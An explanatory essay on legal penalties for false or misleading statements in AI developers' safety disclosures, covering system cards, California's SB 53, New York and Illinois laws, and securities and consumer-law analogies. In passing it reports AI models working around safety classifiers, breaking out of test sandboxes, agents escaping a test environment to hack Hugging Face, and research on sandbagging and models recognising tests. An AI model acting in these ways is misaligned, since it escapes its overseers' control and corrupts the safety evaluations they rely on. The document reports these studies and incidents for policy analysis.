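# Penalties for false or misleading statements in AI developers' safety disclosures

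## From voluntary system cards to legally required reports

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about what the models can do, how the companies tested them for danger, and which safeguards they put in place, but until recently they did so by choice. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of such models to publish some of this material and has forbidden them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Materially" means on a point that matters to the people relying on the statement. The European Commission can fine companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about their models.

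The case for such penalties is that the company that writes the report also sells the model, and knows far more about it than the report's readers do. A penalty might make the report more honest. It might also change nothing, if nobody can catch a false statement, or make things worse, if the company's lawyers decide that vague statements are safest. The outcome depends a good deal on what the reports contain.

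### What a system card contains

A system card, or model card, is the document that a developer publishes with a new model. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described it as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before release. Some cards have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

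About thirty pages near the front deal with catastrophic risk. The next chapters cover cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's behaviour as an agent, and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its makers and users intend. A chapter on the model's possible welfare follows, and then forty pages of capability scores.

The pages on chemical and biological weapons are a fair example of the reasoning. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few specialists a team would need to develop a new type. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Outside and in-house experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to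 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist rated its help 0. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that it should treat the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

No formula leads from the scores to that conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher score would have changed the answer. The chapter's most important sentence is therefore a company's judgment about its own product, and a reader can accept every score without knowing whether to accept that judgment.

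### What only the developer can confirm

Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house, but outsiders can check some of them. Anybody with an account can send Fable 5.1 harmful requests and count the refusals, or rerun a public benchmark. Site owners can also use their server logs to check one claim about training data, that Anthropic's web crawler obeys the instructions they post for crawlers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model on AI research and development, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own assessment.

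Other statements rest on records that never leave the company. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no case of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. To confirm these findings, an outsider would need the logs, the rule for what counted as a case, and some idea of how many cases the monitor misses. Anthropic also states that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, a claim about the inner workings of a private company. OpenAI similarly reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the count because the tasks are internal.

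A system card lists only the tests that the developer chose to report. Only the developer knows what other tests it ran, so even a careful reader cannot tell what is missing.

The companies' own corrections give a rough idea of how errors come to light. In a change log dated 25 June 2026 for the earlier Mythos 5 card, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section, a mismatch that any patient reader could have spotted. In the same entry, Anthropic admitted that the card described a change to one benchmark's grading that it had not yet made in the runs behind the published scores. An outsider could hardly have noticed this error from the scores. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. These look like honest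 mistakes (the first had made the model sound more dangerous than Anthropic believed), and the companies deserve credit for publishing the corrections. But they show that untrue statements get into cards without anyone meaning to deceive.

A dispute from November 2026 is harder to classify. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz contrasted this estimate with the conclusion in Anthropic's 5.2 card that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. The estimate makes a confident "no" harder to defend, but it doesn't prove the card wrong, because METR's central figure is slightly below a doubling and concerns a later internal model. Readers could debate the card's conclusion this way only because someone other than Anthropic had published a number.

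### Frameworks, transparency reports and their readers

In the findings at the head of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It did not accuse anyone of lying, and its main remedy was a duty to publish two documents.

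A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or other crimes unsupervised, or escaping control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. These duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained,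 or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic calls its version the Frontier Compliance Framework and also uses it for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI models.

A framework sets out rules in advance, while a transparency report covers one model and is due by the time the developer releases it. The basic report needs only a website, a way to make contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A large developer that used no outside evaluators could meet that requirement by saying so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits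 by independent assessors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), then convened the working group whose advice preceded the narrower law.

Under SB 53, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card. One document can now contain both statements the law requires and statements the company volunteers. In Anthropic's September card, the summary of the weapons assessment is the kind of information SB 53 requires from a large developer, but the statute does not require the welfare chapter or most of the capability scores. The card presents the required and voluntary material in the same tone.

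Many people rely on system cards, often at second hand. A business deciding whether to give a model access to its files may read the card, or an article about it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the company's finding that the model had used files or credentials outside its test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, against 21% for the previous version. International assessments also draw on developers' published results, alongside academic research. One example is the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An error that only the developer can correct can therefore spread to news coverage and international assessments.

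Regulators read the public documents but also receive reports that the public does not see. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts California with the EU, where comparable disclosures go directly to regulators.

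### The liability that already existed

Even when system cards were voluntary, general law on deception applied to them, because a company that published one was making public statements about a product it sold.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent ones, and state prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Securities law forbids material misstatements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, and it applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones. It also covers half-truths, statements that are literally true but misleading because of what they leave out. These laws don't mention AI, but their general terms can cover AI developers' statements.

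SB 53 leaves this general liability in place. Its closing provisions, as reproduced by AGORA, add its duties to those under other laws and preserve existing rights and remedies. Covered developers therefore faced only general liability before 2026 and have since faced specific liability under SB 53 as well.

It is not obvious how much SB 53's specific rule on false statements adds to general law. General law works best for people who bought something, because an investor must have traded and a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. If a company misreports a bioweapons test on page 20 of its card, few customers will have bought a subscription because of that page, and most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders. California prosecutors could already partly fill this gap, since they do not have to prove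 that anybody lost money. SB 53 goes further by singling out statements about catastrophic risk, whoever reads them. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 400 times the old $2,500, but courts can find many violations in one widely read statement, so the real ratio may be much lower. The duty to publish is a clearer change, because before 2026 a developer worried about liability could have left a risk assessment out.

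All this limits what a comparison of older and newer cards can show. The older cards do not show how developers write when they face no legal risk. The newer ones appeared in a year when models, European rules and public scrutiny were also changing, so any of these changes could have caused an improvement.

### What a penalty would have to achieve

"Trustworthy" covers several qualities, and a penalty may improve one while damaging another.

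A document should be true, and its wording should not mislead. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes a borderline case. Anthropic had changed its definition of the higher weapons threshold in a way that, in Mowshowitz's view, made it harder for a model to reach. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. Someone who read only the card could have missed that the standard had changed, even though the card included the new definition.

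A document is complete if it contains what a reader needs to judge the risk, including the bad results. An accurate card can still omit the one test that went badly. Such omissions are closest to the legislature's own complaint about voluntary reporting.

A statement is specific if it tells the reader something about this model that would not be equally true of any other. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called an OpenAI card from earlier in 2026 thin and "pro forma" and doubted that its tests would have detected a new danger, but he did not call it false. In his review of a later card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he skipped many passages that he said need to be there in case something goes wrong but look just as one would expect. He is one reader with strong opinions, but a document written with lawyers in mind could plausibly fill up with such passages.

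Last, a statement is checkable if someone other than the developer can access the evidence. A specific statement isn't necessarily checkable. For example, no outsider can check the figure "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions."

A penalty makes developers' statements more accurate only if four conditions hold. First, the law must cover the statement. SB 53's ban covers a claim about weapons risk, but only general law covers an inflated score on an office-work benchmark. Second, someone must be able to discover that the statement is false, and must then tell a person with the power to act. Third, the expected penalty (the chance of being caught and penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty) must exceed what the developer gains from the falsehood. A one-in-ten chance of paying the full $1 million is an expected penalty of $100,000, while the smallest company that counts as a large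 frontier developer takes in about $1.4 million a day. Lawsuits and lost reputation would also harm the developer, perhaps much more than the fine. Fourth, the developer must respond by making its statements accurate, when it could often just delete them. For example, Anthropic could probably drop the 0.01% figure from its next card and still comply with SB 53.

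## What California and other US states prohibit

### The two bans

Section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code determines whether SB 53 covers a developer's statement. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it consists of two bans and an exemption.

No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers, the only ones required to write frontier AI frameworks, also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented and complied with those frameworks.

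The ban on misstating how a developer manages catastrophic risk overlaps with the ban on misstating its compliance with its own framework, because following the framework is part of managing that risk. A large developer that falsely claimed to have run every weapons test in its framework would probably violate both. The ban on misstating compliance matters most for claims that have little to do with the risk itself, such as a claim that the right executives approved a release.

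Both bans apply wherever the developer makes the statement, so a blog post, a chief executive's interview or a confidential summary for the Office of Emergency Services can break the law just as a system card can. The drafters could have limited the bans to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, as they did with the redaction rule in the same section. It is less clear whether the bans cover a researcher's post about a model from a personal account, because the act has no rule for deciding when an employee speaks for the company.

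SB 53's ban on misstating risk covers only catastrophic risk from the developer's own models, so it does not apply to false claims about a competitor's model or about AI in general. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of what can go wrong with a chatbot. A developer could misstate how often its model gives bad advice to people in crisis, or how it handles their personal data, without breaking SB 53, although general deception law might still apply. The ban would not have covered OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench scores even if OpenAI had faked them.

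The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already get, in much the same form, from sources other than an AI model. A developer accused of understating its model's help with biological weapons could therefore argue that the model only repeated what was in textbooks, and the case would then depend on whether that was true.

The ban also covers overstating risk. A company that exaggerated its model's cyberattack capabilities to impress investors would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, just like a company that hid them.

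### Good faith and reasonableness

Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose that a developer reports no sabotage in 10,000 test runs, and it later turns out that the monitoring software was off for half of them. If the staff believed the report, they acted in good faith, but the Attorney General could still argue that a reasonable company would have checked that the monitor was on. The exemption would not protect a claim that its author knew was false, even if it looked reasonable to outsiders.

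SB 53 therefore covers careless false statements as well as lies, but not every honest mistake. Anthropic's mistake over "low" and "very low" alignment risk seems clearly to qualify for the exemption, if it was material at all. Judgments such as that a model falls short of the CB-2 weapons threshold will be harder to assess, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a reasonable developer would have concluded.

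### The penalty and the developers it leaves out

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that breaks either ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies when the developer fails to publish or send a required document, report a serious incident, or follow its own framework.

The act does not define what makes a violation severe or explain how to count violations. If a developer repeats one false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, the maximum penalty for that claim could be $1 million or $3 million. The section allows only monetary penalties. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have let the Attorney General seek court orders and punitive damages.

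Only the California Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so enforcement depends on one office that has many other responsibilities. A customer, rival or academic who finds a false statement can report it but cannot sue the developer under the law.

Every frontier developer is subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to large ones. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less can break the ban without owing that penalty.

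Such companies may be few, but they could matter. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A start-up could train a frontier model with investors' money before it had much revenue, and a company whose sales rose sharply in March would not count as large until the following January. Business groups objected to the revenue threshold for a related reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that small companies can also build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

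The most plausible remedy against smaller developers is an indirect one, through the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 leaves that law in force, so a prosecutor could argue that breaching SB 53's ban, which applies to developers of every size, is an "unlawful" business practice. The maximum penalty would be only $2,500 per violation, though a court could also order the developer to stop. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately penalised only large companies and left enforcement to the Attorney General. But the clause that reserves lawsuits for the Attorney General covers only the penalty in its own section, so the prosecutor's argument seems stronger.

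### What a developer may black out

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

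The five-year rule preserves some evidence. If a developer blacks out a paragraph of its risk assessment and summarises it as reassuring, the original should still exist when someone questions the summary. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General explicit authority to request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers to get them or wait for a lawsuit.

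SB 53's redaction rule preserves less than it seems to. Transparency reports need only contain summaries, and a developer that leaves a bad result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to mark or explain the omission, even though the omission may make the summary misleading. The duty to keep records also covers the redacted information, not the logs behind a published figure, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to keep the monitoring data behind its "fewer than 0.01%".

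The business groups argued for a weaker rule that would exempt developers from disclosing confidential information, rather than require them to disclose it and justify each redaction. Readers would then have lost the only sign that something was missing.

### How the bill became milder

SB 53 was stricter until its last weeks in the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September 2025, lists amendments that legislators had just made to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments added the good-faith exemption, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a scale of penalties that rose with the seriousness of the violation. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and made assessments of internal use confidential. The committee described the result as much more lenient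 than SB 1047. Governor Newsom signed the bill later that month.

There is a good case for the exemption, because statements about catastrophic risk are often forecasts, and even a careful developer will sometimes get them wrong. A developer that could lose $10 million for an honest judgment that later evidence overturned would have strong reason to make fewer judgments in public. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that even with the exemption, a company's safest course might be to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, especially when its views go against prevailing opinion. The exemption weakens the incentive to stay silent but does not remove it, since a company might still have to show in court that an unpopular view was reasonable.

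The opposing argument is that proof is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence of what it believed and had checked. "Reasonable" will also tend to mean what similar companies do, and only a handful of companies build these models. If they all test for sabotage in the same inadequate way, each can cite the others' practice as evidence that its own was reasonable.

Even after the cut, the business groups called the penalty excessive. They complained that a company could owe $1 million for a possible "paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. The complaint has some merit for a late filing but much less for a false statement, which breaks the law only if it is material and is exempt if it was honest and reasonable. A right to correct would also work poorly for false statements, because a developer could mislead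 the public until somebody noticed and then correct the statement without penalty.

The case against cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million rests mostly on comparing those sums with company revenue and the cost of enforcement. For the smallest company that counts as large, $10 million is 2% of a year's revenue and $1 million is 0.2%, and both shares shrink as revenue grows. The analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, also titled *SB 53* (2025), repeats an estimate that the state's Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired enforcement staff. A single contested case against a company with excellent lawyers could cost the state a good part of the maximum penalty. The Attorney General might sue anyway, to establish in public that a company had misled people.

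Anthropic supported the amended bill. In its letter to the legislature, it argued that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and several other developers already did. The two claims are compatible, but the second suggests that Anthropic did not expect the law to change its own documents much.

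### New York and Illinois

New York started with a different rule. According to an article in the National Law Review, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act banned only knowing falsehoods, including misleading omissions, and only in documents the act required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says it closely follows California's law in many respects.

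The bans and the exemption in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. Those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315 and which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, do too. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the penalties differ from California's and describes the Illinois scheme as a mirror of New York's.

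| Law | Rule on false statements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, before the September 2025 amendments | Ban with no good-faith exemption | $10 million |
| California, final | Ban on any material statement about catastrophic risk, with exemption | $1 million per violation |
| New York, original | Ban on knowing falsehoods in required documents | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York, amended | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
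| Illinois | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90% but extended the ban to interviews and blog posts, and a careless falsehood can now violate it. The amendment also removed the word "omissions." That probably makes little difference to half-truths, which are still misleading statements, but it may matter when a developer says nothing about a subject.

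Because New York and Illinois set a higher penalty for repeat violations, ten violations would cost a developer at most $28 million in either state, compared with $10 million in California. Developers publish one system card for the whole country, so from January 2027 a single false sentence could lead to lawsuits from three attorneys general. The combined maximum penalty would be $3 million if the sentence were a first violation in each state.

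Like California, New York and Illinois ban false statements by every frontier developer but penalise only large ones. The New York and Illinois acts explicitly rule out private lawsuits under them. As in California, prosecutors may be able to use general law instead. A New York Insurance Association bulletin on new legislation lists a separate 2026 law that expands the New York Attorney General's powers against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices.

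Differences in the states' other provisions affect how much the bans can achieve. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of its approach. A more detailed framework gives prosecutors more to compare with the developer's conduct. Illinois requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable so that people can verify claims more easily, and it requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Penalties in Illinois go into a fund belonging to the Attorney General, which might make the office slightly more eager to bring cases.

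In Illinois, the ban on misstating compliance with a framework takes effect a year before the duty to publish one, which begins in 2028. Large developers already have frameworks because of California law, and the Illinois definition seems broad enough to cover those frameworks, so the ban probably applies from the start.

### Federal law and free speech

Federal law could displace all of these state prohibitions. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (preemption). SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore excuse a developer from publishing a test result, but a contract is unlikely to require the developer to lie about one.

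When Hochul signed the New York amendment in March 2026, Cooley described the states as leading in the absence of federal legislation. In July, the Daily Herald reported Pritzker's complaint that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law. In December 2025, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these challenges depend on persuading judges. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), a legal database's copy of the penalty clause, still lists only the 2025 act as the clause's source.

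State laws could also let a federal standard replace some of their own requirements. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rule, but this does not affect their bans on false statements. Illinois's provision is broader. A developer that meets an approved federal standard counts, to that extent, as complying with the whole act, and might argue that this includes the ban. Illinois can approve a federal standard only if it requires independent audits, so a developer that won this argument would still have to be audited.

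The First Amendment is the other threat, and it affects the duty to publish differently from the ban on false statements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express views on controversial matters. An AI developer could make the same argument about having to publish its opinion of catastrophic risk. California would reply that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and requires a factual account of tests on a product they sell.

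California's ban on false or misleading statements is easier to defend for system cards than for an interview in which a chief executive discusses the dangers of AI in general and his own models in particular. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, but such an interview looks more like public debate, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose all protection merely because it is false. New York's original rule, which covered only knowing falsehoods in required documents, would have been constitutionally safer. California's good-faith exemption helps because it protects a speaker who is honestly and reasonably wrong.

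SB 53 is severable, so if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish risk assessments and leave the ban on false statements in place. A developer could then choose not to publish a risk assessment, as it could before 2026, but would still risk a penalty for a false statement in any assessment it published.

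## When a statement about model risk is false or misleading

No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not change that. The state sued in November 2026 over a July cyberattack in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the hack, but whether it covers OpenAI's earlier public statements about its precautions is a separate question.

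A judge applying SB 53 would probably look first to US securities law, where courts have debated what "material" and "misleading" mean for decades, and then to California consumer law. Both help only by analogy, because securities law protects investors and consumer law protects customers, while SB 53 doesn't say which readers it protects.

The act's stated purposes offer some help in interpreting "misleading." The text that AGORA reproduces directs courts to interpret the act liberally, and the act's findings call for "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, "misleading" should be read broadly, because evidence that gives policymakers the wrong impression can be worse than none. A developer would answer that courts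 traditionally read penalty provisions narrowly.

### Whether the point matters

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact omitted when shareholders are asked to vote on a deal is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, covering anything a shareholder *might* find important, partly because companies would then overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

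Suppose a developer treats virology scores above 0.80 as notable, as Anthropic does, and reports 0.78 when the true score was 0.82. That error is more likely to be material than reporting 0.86 for 0.90, though both are off by 0.04. But if the developer's conclusion does not depend on any particular score, it can argue that even the first error would not have changed anyone's mind. A published rule linking scores to conclusions would make this argument much harder.

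In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. By that reasoning, small changes in the probability of a catastrophe can matter a great deal. If the chance of a $1 billion accident rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected damage rises from $100,000 to $1 million. But nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to say how far one test result should move them.

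### Opinions and what they imply

The most important sentences in a system card are often opinions. The leading decision on when a company is liable for an opinion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors when it sold shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers both an "untrue statement of a material fact" and the omission of facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. Investors suing under section 11 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

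The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A chief executive who says "our TVs have the highest resolution on the market" has misstated a fact if a rival released a better one last month. If she says she *believes* it, and does, her statement is true even though the rival's TV is better. She would still be liable if she knew the rival's TV was better, or if she supported her opinion with a false fact, such as a patent the company did not have.

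An honest opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. If a company says "we believe our conduct is lawful", investors will assume it asked a lawyer. The statement may mislead them if the company didn't, or if its lawyers disagreed. The Court noted that, under the common law, courts draw this inference most readily when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. AI developers have this kind of knowledge about their models.

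The Court also set limits. A company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior ones approved. Readers must consider hedges and the surrounding text. An investor who sues must identify particular facts about what the company knew or failed to investigate, which the Court called "no small task". The Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

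SB 53 could be stricter than section 11, because it bans false "statements" without limiting them to statements of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that a ban on untrue statements "full stop" would have included opinions. California could therefore argue that a mistaken opinion about catastrophic risk is a false statement, and that only the good-faith exemption protects the developer. The developer would say that it makes little sense to call an uncertain judgment "false". The two readings often lead to the same result, because a developer that formed its opinion carelessly may have implied a basis it lacked, and would also struggle to show that the opinion was reasonable.

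SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. California courts usually put that burden on the party claiming an exemption, which here would be the developer.

### Half-truths, silence and vague praise

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", even when the company had a duty to disclose. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by saying only that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission by saying nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil whose use a new international shipping rule would sharply restrict. An investor complained that Macquarie's reports had not discussed the rule, although a securities regulation required companies to disclose known trends.

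SB 53's ban also applies to making a "statement", so a court would probably make the same distinction. A developer that publishes nothing about its model's capacity for sabotage has not made a misleading statement about sabotage. But a large developer must summarise the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework. Omitting an assessment's results could mean that it failed to publish a compliant report, which is a separate violation.

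The good-faith exemption would not cover that second violation. In AGORA's copy, the exemption begins "This subdivision does not apply", and the subdivision contains only the bans on false and misleading statements. The duty to publish comes earlier in the section and has no such exception. A developer that honestly and reasonably left out a required result could therefore use the exemption against a charge of misleading readers, but not against a charge of publishing an incomplete report. To contest the latter, it would have to argue that a "summary" need not include every result.

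Courts also dismiss claims over vague praise, or "puffery", on the ground that no reasonable person relies on it. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures as puffery, but not its claims about the number of channels and the length of the programme guide. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court also treated a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance as puffery.

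AI developers make many vague statements about safety. After California sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson wrote, "We take misalignment seriously", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is hard to imagine what evidence could prove that sentence false. The phrase "robust monitoring" is probably also puffery on its own, but if it appears beside a description of software that checks every action an agent takes, a reader could fairly treat it as a summary of that description.

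### What California consumer law adds

The Unfair Competition Law bans "fraudulent" business practices, meaning those likely to deceive members of the public. Courts ask whether a significant share of the audience, acting reasonably, would probably be misled. If a statement targets a particular group, they consider how that group would understand it. Even a literally true statement can break the law if it is likely to deceive. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, prosecutors do not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the statement.

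*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is a useful parallel because it concerned a company's statements about its own conduct rather than an ordinary advertisement. Nike had used press releases and letters to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court allowed a claim under the state's consumer laws to proceed, but the parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

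The audience matters for system cards because readers may understand the same sentence differently. A safety researcher knows that "no evidence of capability" can mean that little testing was done, but a hospital manager deciding whether to buy the product may take it to mean that the model is safe. If a court considered only how specialists would read a statement, developers could rely on qualifications that most other people would miss. SB 53's purpose of informing the public supports considering the wider audience.

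The Unfair Competition Law has no general exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith. SB 53's exemption for such statements applies only to its own bans, so a statement that is exempt under SB 53 could still lead to a case under the Unfair Competition Law. The penalty per violation would be smaller, but the state would have less to prove about the developer's state of mind.

### Why honest errors are common

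Showing that an AI model cannot do something is much harder than counting stock or measuring a television's resolution, because a failed attempt may be due to a bad prompt, missing tools or too little time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability.

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how easily efforts to draw out a model's full abilities can fail. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do worse than they could on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden ability. Further training did, even with a single correct example of the task, but it also raised the scores of some models that had not been hiding anything. Because the researchers created the deception themselves, the experiment does not show how often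 models sandbag in practice. It does suggest that an ordinary test can underestimate a model even when the model is not sandbagging.

Models can also recognise tests, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison score was 0.92. The study did not measure whether the models then changed their behaviour, and newer models may be better at recognising tests.

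Small samples also make it hard to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer that reported zero successes would be telling the truth, but if it also said that the model could not do the task, it might be wrong without having lied.

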